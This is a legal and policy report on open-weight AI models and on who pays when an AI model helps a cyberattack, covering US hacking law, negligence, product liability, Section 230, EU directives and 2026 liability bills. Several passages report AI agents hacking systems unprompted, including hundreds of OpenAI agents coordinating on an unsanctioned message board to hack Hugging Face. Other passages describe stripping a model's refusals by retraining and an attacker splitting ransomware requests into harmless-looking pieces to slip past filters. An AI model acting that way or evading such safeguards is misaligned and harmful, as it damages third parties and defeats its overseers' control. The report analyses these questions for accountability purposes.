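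One feared measure was the Entity List, Commerce's register of foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Commerce had listed none of the companies over distillation by mid-October. A listing would have restricted what Americans could send to Moonshot, including chips. It would not have made downloading Kimi K3 illegal or affected the copies already on American computers. The measure is therefore much better suited to slowing the development of Moonshot's next model than to preventing misuse of Kimi K3.

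Another proposal was to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. That would directly affect use inside the United States, and the defendants would be American companies with assets a court can seize. But liability based on a model's origin would treat careful and careless hosts the same. It would also push customers from services that keep logs to private machines that nobody monitors, which would make attackers harder to catch.

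American companies opposed broad restrictions. On 22 July, 179 start-ups signed a letter organised by the Little Tech Association, warning that a ban could put many of them out of business. Nearly half of the start-ups surveyed had built products directly on Chinese open-weight models. Huxiu reports that about 80 percent of American open-source AI start-ups pitching to the investment firm a16z built on Chinese models.

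Two days later, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published a second letter, which Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) summarises. The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and altered versions are hard to trace. They argued that defenders need capabilities comparable to attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They also asked lawmakers to distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful copying. More than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). OpenAI joined after the first release, but Anthropic had not signed when Huxiu's article appeared.

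Many of the letter's signatories have a financial interest in open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Microsoft rents out the servers. Anthropic has the opposite interest, since free models compete with Claude. The letter's concession about risk is more credible because it goes against the signatories' interests. Its claim about defenders is plausible, but the signatories would need figures on flaws fixed with open models to establish it.

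In a joint report of 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compared Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers kept buying that equipment because it was cheap and it worked, and removing it later cost billions of dollars. The report recommends, among other measures, building an American alternative, finding out which models organisations run, sharing threat information and punishing illicit distillation.

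The comparison with Huawei is good on dependence, which the start-ups confirm in their letter, but weaker on security. Huawei's equipment sat inside telephone networks and needed updates from its maker, whereas a company can run Kimi K3 on a machine with no connection to China and replace it with another model much more cheaply than a carrier can replace its masts. The committee's warning that ordinary evaluations may miss some of the models' security flaws still applies to an isolated machine. These concerns have little to do with cyber misuse, because an attacker is unlikely to care where the model came from.

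### Risk duties and displaced risk

The argument for putting duties on open-weight developers is that they have only one chance to make a model safe, before they release it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends setting the safety margin differently for open models, because most protections that a host could add later are unavailable. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) similarly argues that everything a developer does before release matters more because release is irreversible. A law that required only hosted models to pass a test would also reward the riskier choice, because a developer could avoid the test by publishing the model's weights.

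Gomes argues, by contrast, that restricting access without a supervised alternative moves the risk elsewhere. He expects people to turn to informal channels, foreign cloud companies, or providers outside Western rules. Few countries can train a frontier model, and by one count only 30 have public cloud regions with the right chips. Open weights are therefore one of the few ways poorer countries can have AI they control.

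His evidence for displacement is mixed. He cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of controlled Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. This is good evidence that people evade controls, but not that the controls made matters worse, because the smugglers' customers still had to pay more and wait longer. He also cites a survey in which 69 percent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using banned public AI tools, but this is a poor guide to what criminals would do without open weights.

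As Gomes notes, retraining can also strip safeguards from closed models when the host lets customers train them. But the host, unlike the developer of a downloaded model, can inspect the training examples, test the result and withdraw it. Gomes proposes building checks into AI chips so that large training runs leave a signed record and the most capable models run only on approved machines. He accepts that chips already in use would stay outside the system for years. A server that can run a hacking model today will probably still work in 2030, so this is at best a slow remedy for cyber misuse.

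American restrictions could also push development elsewhere. Schiffer, writing in Just Security in August, argued that shutting down American open-weight work would probably not slow China and would shift worldwide use towards Chinese models. This is a strong objection to a ban but a much weaker one to a few weeks of testing, which burdens a developer little if it is already selling the model as a hosted service during the tests.

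### Who answers for an altered model

Suppose a developer in California publishes a model that refuses requests to attack other people's systems. A stranger retrains it to comply and posts the result, an American company hosts that version, and a customer uses it to steal from a clinic. The clinic might sue the developer, the stranger, the hosting company and the customer.

The developer's best defence against a product liability claim is that someone else changed the model. In many American states, a manufacturer can avoid liability if another person substantially altered the product, unless the alteration was foreseeable. Removing a model's refusals is easy to foresee, since researchers have published instructions and the developer gave everyone permission to modify the weights. A court would first have to accept that a free file is a product, and then consider how the criminal's own part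 in the harm affects the developer's liability.

The defence that a third party retrained the model fails if the original model would have helped anyway. This gives developers a modest reason to train refusals into open models even though users can remove them.

The clinic could also argue that the developer was negligent in publishing the model, a claim that does not depend on who altered it later. The test would be what a careful developer would have done, with industry practice as evidence. A developer that published a strong hacking model without testing it would compare poorly with Z.ai, which delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 because of cyber risk. Disclaimers in the licence would give the developer little protection, because they bind the people who accept the licence, and the clinic never did.

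European law places more responsibility on the person who makes the change. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control counts as its manufacturer. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It compensates only natural persons, so the clinic could not recover its own business losses under it, although an injured patient might have a claim.

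The AI Act has a gap for modified models. A person who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant. The Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the original training compute, or 10^26 operations for a model trained with 3 × 10^26. Training on ten examples is enough to remove a model's refusals, so the most dangerous changes fall far below the threshold, as Gomes points out.

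The hosting company is often the most sensible defendant after the attacker. *Responsibility follows control*, a blog post, recommends aiming each rule at whoever controls the relevant part. Its example is American bars, which in many states can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. A host that ignores a customer's obvious attack on a clinic is in a similar position. The download site is more like a shop that sold the customer a bottle last month, because it knows far less about what happened next. A fair rule would make the host liable for failing to act on signs of misuse that it saw or should have seen, whether the model was American or Chinese.

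If the customer had run the altered model on a private machine, there would be no host to sue. If the developer were in Beijing, an American judgment against it would also be hard to collect. The clinic would then probably have to seek damages from the stranger and the thief, if anyone could identify them.

### Release duties that could work

No law can sensibly require an open-weight developer to recall its model or monitor every user. It can require several things before publication:

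- The developer tests the model with its refusals removed and again after retraining it on attack material.
- It offers the model as a hosted service first and publishes the weights after a fixed period, unless the tests or the early misuse are alarming.
- It uses the waiting period to scan widely used software and send the flaws, with suggested fixes, to the maintainers.
- It publishes the test results and a digital fingerprint of the released file, so that investigators who find a copy can identify it.

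Developers already do some of this. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, and Z.ai's delay shows that even a company competing on openness will wait. How long a developer waits should depend on how much better its model is at hacking than those already public, and on how quickly maintainers can handle the reports. A developer should not have to wait if its model is no better at hacking than its open rivals.

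If the duties began at a set level of tested ability, large companies would bear most of the cost. A university that publishes a small translation model would have to run only a short test, or none. Small laboratories near the threshold would need help, because few of them employ the specialists needed to test a model after hostile retraining.

An American statute could impose these duties on Meta or OpenAI, but it would be much harder to enforce against Moonshot or Z.ai, which can publish from China. The EU's fines and withdrawal orders also apply to foreign developers that place a model on its market, but they cannot remove copies that people already hold privately. China could impose a waiting period on its own developers, but its October draft would give new open-source releases automatic licences.

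## What a victim of an AI-assisted attack must prove under present law

A victim has a better chance of collecting damages when the model that helped the attacker ran on a company's own servers, because that company can be found and has assets. But as of early December 2026, no American court was known to have made an AI developer pay for a cyberattack committed by one of its users.

Suppose ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money for the key, hits a food wholesaler in Fresno, California. The attacker wrote it with an AI model hosted by the model's developer, using an ordinary paid account and asking for one harmless-looking piece at a time. The developer's filter flagged two of his sessions, but no employee looked at them until after the attack. The wholesaler refuses to pay and closes for nine days. It spends $200,000 restoring its systems, loses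 $600,000 in profit, and throws away $50,000 worth of produce because its cold-storage software stopped working.

### Claims against the attacker

The attacker has committed at least two crimes under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking law, even though a model wrote the code. Intentionally damaging a computer by sending it harmful code carries up to ten years in prison for a first offence, and extortion up to five, according to an older manual by the Justice Department's Computer Crime & Intellectual Property Section.

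A criminal court can order a convicted attacker to pay restitution, but probably not for all of the victim's losses. In Lagos v. United States (2018), the Supreme Court held that the restitution statute does not cover the cost of a private investigation that a victim starts on its own. The wholesaler spent part of its $200,000 on such an investigation.

Section 1030(g) of the CFAA also lets anyone who suffers damage or loss claim compensation from "the violator" (*§ 7.06 Civil Liability Under the CFAA*). The victim must show one of five listed kinds of harm, and a business will usually choose a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The victim must sue within two years of the attack or of discovering the damage. The Act's definition of loss includes revenue lost while a service is down and the cost of restoring data, so nearly all of the wholesaler's $850,000 should qualify.

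Collecting the money is much harder. The legal blog CYB3RCRIM3 (2006) found only about 50 reported cases under section 1030(g) and explained that most people who commit these crimes have no assets to pay a judgment. The count is old, but the explanation still holds, and an attacker in another country may never learn of the suit.

### Why the hacking statute does not reach the developer

Section 1030(g) forbids suits "for the negligent design or manufacture of computer hardware, computer software, or firmware", so the wholesaler cannot sue the developer under the CFAA for designing its safeguards carelessly. The bar applies only to suits under that subsection and does not affect claims under state law. Congress added it in 2001, after a case about faulty floppy-disk controllers that could corrupt data. Heartfield's *Order Denying Motions for Partial Summary Judgment* had let the CFAA claims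 against Toshiba and NEC proceed in 1999, and Toshiba then settled for about $2.1 billion.

The wholesaler might instead argue that the developer itself broke into its computers, since the developer's model wrote the tools. A ruling of 4 August 2026 makes this argument very weak. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an AI assistant that can shop through a user's Amazon account. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted an injunction against Perplexity because the user, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon's computers. The court described the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", as quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). It also relied on the rule that ambiguities in a criminal statute favour the defendant. *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking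 Decision* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026) reports that this was the first federal appeals ruling on how the Act applies to AI agents.

By the same reasoning, the man who used the model accessed the wholesaler's servers. But Comet worked through the users' own computers, and the answer might differ for an agent that runs entirely on its host's servers. The court said it was not deciding whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the part of civil law that covers negligence and similar wrongs.

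The CFAA's offence of damaging a computer does not depend on access, but it requires intent to cause damage, which the developer did not have. Intent is also the main obstacle when an AI agent breaks into a system without instructions to do so. The technology blog Techdirt reports a general consensus that such incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic probably did not violate the Act. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Gabriel Weil, a law professor, who warned that agents could do things that would be crimes for a person, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". That gap is smaller in the wholesaler's case because there is a guilty person, although he can't pay.

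### Negligence: duty, breach and factual cause

The wholesaler's most natural claim against the developer is negligence under California law. The wholesaler must prove that the developer owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, that the breach in fact caused the attack and was closely enough connected to it, and that the resulting damage is of a kind the law compensates.

People in California generally owe others ordinary care but usually have no duty to protect a stranger from someone else's crime. In Brown v. USA Taekwondo (2021), the state's Supreme Court confirmed that a duty can arise if the defendant's acts increased the danger, or if the defendant has a special relationship with the victim or the wrongdoer.

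The wholesaler will argue that the developer increased the danger because its model wrote the ransomware. The developer's best precedent is Modisette v. Apple (2018). A driver on a FaceTime video call crashed and killed a five-year-old girl, and her family sued Apple for leaving out a lock-out feature that it had patented. A California appeals court found that Apple owed them no duty. A court could reasonably distinguish the cases because FaceTime only distracted the driver, whereas the model produced the ransomware that did the damage. But it would also weigh how a new duty would affect the many people who use models to write ordinary software.

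The argument from a special relationship starts with Tarasoff, the California case about a patient who told his therapist that he meant to kill a young woman and then did. Lawfare explains that therapists must take reasonable care to protect others once they determine, or should determine, that a patient seriously threatens violence against "reasonably identifiable victims". If the wholesaler's name appeared in a flagged session, the developer could have identified the victim just as easily. But a therapist treats the patient and is trained to judge how dangerous he is, while an AI host may have millions of customers it has never met. Extending a duty about violence to cover a company's files would also be a large step, and a trial judge would be unlikely to take it.

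Breach depends on what a reasonably careful developer would have done. The two unread flags are the wholesaler's best evidence. The developer can answer that most flags are false alarms and that no reviewer could read them all immediately. It could easily defend a delay of a few hours, but three weeks would be much harder. Other companies' practice is useful evidence but does not settle the question. In the T.J. Hooper case (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for having no working radios to receive storm warnings, although few tugs carried them.

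The wholesaler must then show that, more probably than not, the attack would have failed or never happened without the breach. Suppose such an attacker succeeds 80 percent of the time with the model's help and 30 percent without it. If the model never spoils an attack that would otherwise have worked, the chance that its help was necessary to a successful attack is

(0.80 − 0.30) / 0.80 = 62.5 percent.

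The wholesaler wins on this point. If attackers without the model succeed half the time, the figure falls to 37.5 percent and the claim fails. A victim must therefore show that the model more than doubled the attacker's chance of success. This is difficult to prove if the attacker got in with a leaked password, used a well-known method, or could have downloaded an open-weight model that would have written the same code. The baseline also includes any help the attacker would have got from a careful developer.

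### When another person's crime breaks the chain

Courts also ask whether the harm followed closely enough from the carelessness. An independent act that comes in between, classically a deliberate crime, can relieve the careless party of liability, and lawyers then call it a superseding cause.

Two Kentucky decisions show how the rule has changed. In Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad (1910), a railway spilled petrol from a derailed tank car and a man struck a match. The court held that the railway could be liable if he had struck it carelessly, but not if he had meant to start a fire. In Britton v. Wooten (1991), a shop had piled rubbish against its building and someone may have set the rubbish on fire. Kentucky's Supreme Court rejected the idea that a third party's crime always relieves the negligent party of liability, and asked instead whether the danger was foreseeable.

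Most American courts now take something like the later approach. If conduct is careless because a crime is likely, the crime does not excuse it. A hotel that leaves its room keys on an open desk cannot avoid liability by blaming the burglar who uses them. Courts have applied this rule to hacking too. In the litigation over the 2017 Equifax breach, a federal judge refused to treat the hackers' crime as breaking the chain of causation, because Equifax was supposed to guard against hackers.

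Foreseeability in the general sense is easy to prove against an AI developer, because the developer tests its models for hacking ability, forbids cyberattacks in its usage rules and runs filters to catch them. Since Anthropic published its account of the 2025 espionage campaign, other developers can hardly claim that they could not have foreseen a user lying about his purpose or dividing an attack into innocent-looking tasks.

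Equifax is a weaker precedent on the relationship between the parties, because the company had collected the personal data of the people who sued it, while the wholesaler has no connection with the developer. In Hamilton v. Beretta (2001), New York's highest court refused to hold gun makers negligent for shootings with illegally obtained pistols, partly because distributors, dealers and traffickers stood between them and the gunmen. A developer that hosts its own model is much closer to the crime, since the attacker is its customer and it can cut off his access during the attack.

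Liability also depends on what the attacker asked for. If he had asked only for a program that encrypts a folder, as any backup company might, a court would probably find no carelessness, or treat his later crime as the sole legal cause. If he had asked for code to spread through a company's network, delete its backups and display a ransom note, the developer could not plausibly claim that the attack was unforeseeable. The Fresno case lies in between, because each piece looked harmless but the session as a whole did not. A jury would have to decide whether a careful developer would have examined whole sessions. The filter flagged two sessions, which suggests that this developer could have done so.

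### Purely economic loss

Even a wholesaler that proves all of this may recover very little. Negligence law covers injury and property damage, but it usually does not cover a stranger's financial loss alone. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles drove residents from their homes, California's Supreme Court held in the Southern California Gas Leak Cases (2019) that local businesses could not recover lost income. The court feared liability with no clear limit. The same worry applies to ransomware, because an attack on one wholesaler also causes losses for its restaurant customers, their suppliers and their staff.

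The spoiled produce is damaged property, so the wholesaler could claim that $50,000 and perhaps the profit it would have made on the food. Its claim to the other $800,000 depends largely on whether encrypting a company's files counts as damaging its property.

Insurance cases suggest how courts might answer, although they depend on the wording of policies. In National Ink & Stitch v. State Auto (2020), a federal court in Maryland held that a ransomware victim had suffered physical loss because its computers lost data and ran slowly. Ohio's Supreme Court decided the opposite in EMOI Services v. Owners Insurance (2022), reasoning that software is intangible and so cannot suffer physical damage. The Maryland view fits the wholesaler's experience better, since a machine that cannot do its work is as useless to its owner as a broken one. But a California judge who followed the Ohio decision would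 reduce an $850,000 claim to little more than the cost of the food.

### Whether a hosted model is a defective product

Under strict product liability, a victim must prove that a defect in the product caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A bystander can sue too, so the wholesaler need not have used the model. The limits on economic loss still apply.

Product liability covers products but not services, and a hosted model has features of both. The company supplies the same program to everyone, as it would a product. But as with a service, customers never take possession of the model, and it writes each answer for one person.

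In the leading case, Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025), a mother alleged that a chatbot had contributed to her 14-year-old son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida let her claims of defective design and failure to warn proceed, and the parties later settled. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the decision left open whether the chatbot was a product, while George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) says the ruling means that it may be one. The second reading is closer to the order, which treated the app as a product insofar as the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. In March 2026, in K.G.M. v. Meta, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent, but the court would not extend product liability to their social media platforms, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*.

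The wholesaler would argue that the model's design is defective because its safeguards let the attacker assemble ransomware piece by piece. Many states require the victim to propose a reasonable alternative design, which is hard to do for a language model. An engineer can move a car's fuel tank and repeat the crash test, but changing a model's training may also alter its behaviour on thousands of unrelated requests.

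A filter that runs beside the model is a better candidate for an alternative design, because experts can test it on the attacker's actual requests. They would also have to count the harmless work it blocks. For example, Anthropic's filter against the bypass that Amazon reported also interrupted ordinary programming more often. California is unusually favourable to victims, because once a victim shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

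A failure-to-warn claim would be almost useless, because the attacker already knew what he was making and a warning to users would not have reached the wholesaler.

### Aiding and abetting

A person who knowingly helps someone else commit a wrong can be liable for it. Section 1030(g) does not mention helpers, and the Supreme Court held in Central Bank of Denver (1994) that courts should not assume that a federal right to sue covers them. The wholesaler would therefore rely on state law. Two recent Supreme Court cases concern federal statutes, but they draw on the same common-law principles and are likely to influence state judges.

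In Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), the family of a man murdered in an attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for helping the terrorist group Islamic State. The family said the companies had known for years that the group used their services to recruit and raise money. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the attack, according to Mayer Brown's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh, et al* (2023). The official summary of the Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* excludes from liability people comparable to passive bystanders or to those who deliver mail that happens to help criminals.

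Smith & Wesson v. Mexico (2025), also unanimous, concerned guns that traffickers had taken to Mexican drug cartels. Mexico alleged that American manufacturers knew some dealers were selling to traffickers and kept supplying those dealers. The Court found this insufficient because Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the manufacturers had assisted, and because failing to police dealers does not amount to joining in their crimes. The Court was also not persuaded by the argument that the manufacturers designed military-style rifles to attract cartels, since many law-abiding Americans buy them too. AI developers can make a similar argument about a model that writes good code, since many people use it lawfully.

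The wholesaler's facts are stronger than Mexico's in that it can point to a single crime, and the model did far more for the attacker than Twitter did for the gunman. Such direct help makes it easier to infer guilty participation, but California courts also require actual knowledge of the specific wrong. Two flags that no employee opened are poor evidence that anyone at the company had that knowledge.

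The result would change if an employee had read the sessions, understood them, and left the account open because the customer was paying well. In Direct Sales v. United States (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a drug company that encouraged a country doctor to order morphine in bulk and kept selling him far more than any lawful practice could use. The developer in the Fresno case, at worst, failed to look at the sessions, which is a reason to sue for negligence, because negligence covers what a defendant should have known.

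### Section 230 and contract terms

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Someone defamed in a Facebook post can therefore usually sue the author but not Facebook. In Gonzalez v. Google, which it decided on the same day as Taamneh, the Supreme Court declined to define the limits of this protection.

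The protection does not cover a service that helped to create the information. The attacker wrote the prompts, but the model wrote the ransomware, so the developer is unlikely to qualify for immunity. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, makes a similar argument about Google's AI summaries, which rewrite their sources instead of passing them on. The developer would have a stronger defence if the attacker had pasted in his own finished code and asked the model only to translate it into another programming language, because most of the harmful content would then be his.

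Victims can also base a claim on the service's design instead of its content. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* describes how courts in California and New Mexico let such claims against Meta proceed in 2026. The wholesaler's complaint about unread flags fits this approach well. On 10 August the Ninth Circuit further weakened Section 230 by holding that it is a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued. Techdirt criticised the decision because the law had been valuable mainly for ending weak cases early. An AI developer may now have to go through costly litigation before an appeals court considers the defence.

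The developer's terms of service will probably cap what it owes customers, but the wholesaler never agreed to them. A victim that is also a customer, as many businesses are, would have to argue that the cap covers faults in the service it bought and not an attack by another customer. California refuses to enforce terms that excuse a company's own fraud or deliberate harm, but overlooking a flag is neither.

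### Court cases up to December 2026

The known cyber cases against AI developers mostly concern unintended actions by AI agents. On 29 September, the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI called the suit meritless (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). Two weeks before the suit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told Congress that developers should be liable for what they build (Uren (2026), in *Bring On the AI Lawsuits*).

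In November, four nonprofit organisations sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the companies' agents made unauthorised attacks on outside systems, including an Australian government healthcare database. The complaint seeks only a court order, and California's Unfair Competition Law does not provide damages to private plaintiffs. Even complete success would therefore not show how the wholesaler could recover its $850,000.

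Suits over violence come closer to the question of who answers for a user's crime, although they concern chatbots and not hacking:

- A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It also told reporters that ChatGPT had given factual answers available across the internet (PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*).
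- Families of victims of a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, say that OpenAI's system flagged the threat but the company did not alert the authorities (Daily Journal's *OpenAI sued over alleged failure to prevent mass shooting* (2026)).
- A woman whose former boyfriend allegedly used ChatGPT to harass her sued for negligence, defective design and negligent entrustment, which means handing something dangerous to a person known to be unfit to have it. *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) is her complaint.

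In the third case, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI on 13 April to keep the man's account locked until a further hearing on 6 May (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)). The order shows that a court will sometimes make a host refuse service to one named user to protect another person. It was a temporary emergency measure, and the judge did not decide whether OpenAI owed the plaintiff damages.

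A federal judge also allowed a suit over Stein-Erik Soelberg's killing of his mother and himself to continue alongside a separate suit in state court. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that OpenAI had objected to facing both cases at once. The ruling resolved that procedural dispute but did not decide whether OpenAI was responsible for the killing.

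The Tumbler Ridge case is the most worth watching for ransomware victims, because it also involves a warning that a company's own system allegedly raised. A ruling for the families would help the wholesaler on the questions of duty and intervening crime. It would not help with economic loss, since the families are suing over deaths and injuries. A ruling for OpenAI would seriously weaken the wholesaler's case, because courts protect people from physical harm more readily than from financial loss.

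Most other chatbot cases concern harm to the user. A California court has coordinated twelve suits alleging that ChatGPT reinforced delusions or encouraged suicide, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). These suits may determine whether a hosted model is a product, but they have little bearing on claims by outsiders whom a user attacks.

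### Product liability in the European Union

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) resolves several of these questions in the victim's favour. Member states had to put it into national law by 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product even when customers use it over the internet, so a hosted model qualifies. Companies cannot use contract terms to limit their liability under the directive.

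The directive also makes proof easier. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and may presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect or its causal link to the damage is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions.

A third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability when a defect also contributed to the damage. The directive's recitals give the example of a hacker who exploits a weakness in a product. That example fits a smart lock that a burglar opens remotely much better than it fits a model that helps someone attack other people's systems. The victim would first have to show that the model was less safe than the public is entitled to expect. Foreseeable use counts in that assessment, but the recitals refer to misuse that is "not unreasonable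 under the circumstances", such as a tired worker's mistake, and that description hardly fits extortion. A victim would have a better chance by showing that the developer broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, because a court must then presume that the product was defective.

The directive compensates only natural persons, so the wholesaler could not claim even if it were in Lyon. The directive also excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes. An employee who had family photographs on the encrypted server could still claim for their loss. The exemption for non-commercial open-source software does not protect a developer that charges for access to its model.

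The Lyon company would have to rely on national law, which varies considerably. French law has a general rule that anyone whose fault causes damage must compensate the victim, and it does not separately bar claims for purely economic loss. Germany's main negligence provision protects listed interests such as health and property, but does not cover financial loss alone. Under either system, the company would normally have to prove fault and causation.

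The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped any victim, including a company, prove a claim based on fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and what an AI system did or failed to do. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

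## Assigning liability: proposed statutes, evidence and the division of a loss

Under present law, the hacked wholesaler in Fresno might recover little more than the cost of its spoiled food. American politicians proposed several liability laws in 2026 that could help victims, but most were reacting to incidents in which AI agents hacked other systems without being told to. A law written for those incidents may not help the victim of a criminal who deliberately used a model to hack, and any victim would still have to prove what the model did.

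### California's vetoed bill

California's legislature passed the best-known earlier attempt, SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harm", keep the ability to shut down models under their control, and hire an outside auditor every year. Critical harm included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million in damage.

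The bill covered harm caused by a criminal who got precise instructions from a model, and harm caused by a model acting with little human supervision. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere, and this exclusion would have been the natural defence for developers in many hacking cases. Only public officials could have enforced the bill's safety duties, so a victim would still have had to sue under ordinary negligence law.

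Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. The first problem is common to compute thresholds used against cyber misuse. A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but does not give victims a new legal claim.

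### The Hawley–Murphy bill on hacking by AI agents

Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Chris Murphy (D-Connecticut) announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. The Hugging Face hack was one of the incidents that prompted the bill. The evaluation group METR found that more than 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them carried out the hack, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

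Existing hacking law does not deal well with such a case, because nobody at OpenAI meant to break into anything. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the reports on the incident would read like a criminal indictment if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent". But *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, as saying he would not consider a charge under the CFAA as it stands. The lawyer Elimu Kajunju disagreed in part, arguing that only the first company to suffer such an incident could claim ignorance, and that later ones knew what their agents might do.

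Kajunju's argument works better for recklessness, which means consciously ignoring a serious risk, than for intent. A company that has read about the Hugging Face hack knows that a test can go wrong, but it does not necessarily know that its next test will break into a particular hospital.

The bill would amend the CFAA to close this gap. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes different standards of criminal and civil liability for the operators and developers of agents. Operators would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases.

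"Should have known" is a negligence standard. American courts seldom imprison people for ordinary carelessness, but Murphy has said that executives could face jail. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley had described the developer's offence as reckless design, which is a much higher standard. Recklessness would be the better test for the criminal part of the bill, and reasonable care for the civil part.

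Whether the bill would cover misuse depends largely on whether an AI agent or a person does the hacking. If an agent breaks into a hospital on a criminal's instructions, the developer's duty to have reasonable safeguards seems to apply just as it would if the agent had escaped from a test. If the criminal only asks a model for code and runs it himself, as in the Fresno case, the bill probably does not apply. Kurt Gaudette of the security company Dragos testified at the hearing about a case close to the boundary between these two, in which a model guided an attacker into a water utility's control network and attempted more than 2,800 attacks on login credentials.

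Victims would also need the new law to override the CFAA's bar on suits over negligent software design. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm proposed a clearer solution at the hearing, which was to let victims sue developers and deployers under the CFAA when an agent commits a cyberattack.

The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027, when the present Congress ends. Its sponsors would then have to introduce it again.

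### The CLAIM Act draft and the AI LEAD Act

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose AI agents cause harm (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). This matters for victims such as a hospital hit by ransomware, which has no contract with the developer and could not sue under a law enforced only by officials.

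Like the Senate bill, the CLAIM draft responds mainly to agents that act on their own. It could help in a misuse case if an agent carried out the attack, but a developer would argue that the harm came from the criminal who instructed it. If Trahan wants to include such cases, the final text should state that a user's criminal instructions do not by themselves excuse the developer.

Hawley had sponsored a broader bill in 2025 with Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat. Their AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products. Bexis (2025) lists four kinds of claim under it: negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability for a defect that makes the system unreasonably dangerous. The contents page of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* refers to harm to businesses as well as consumers.

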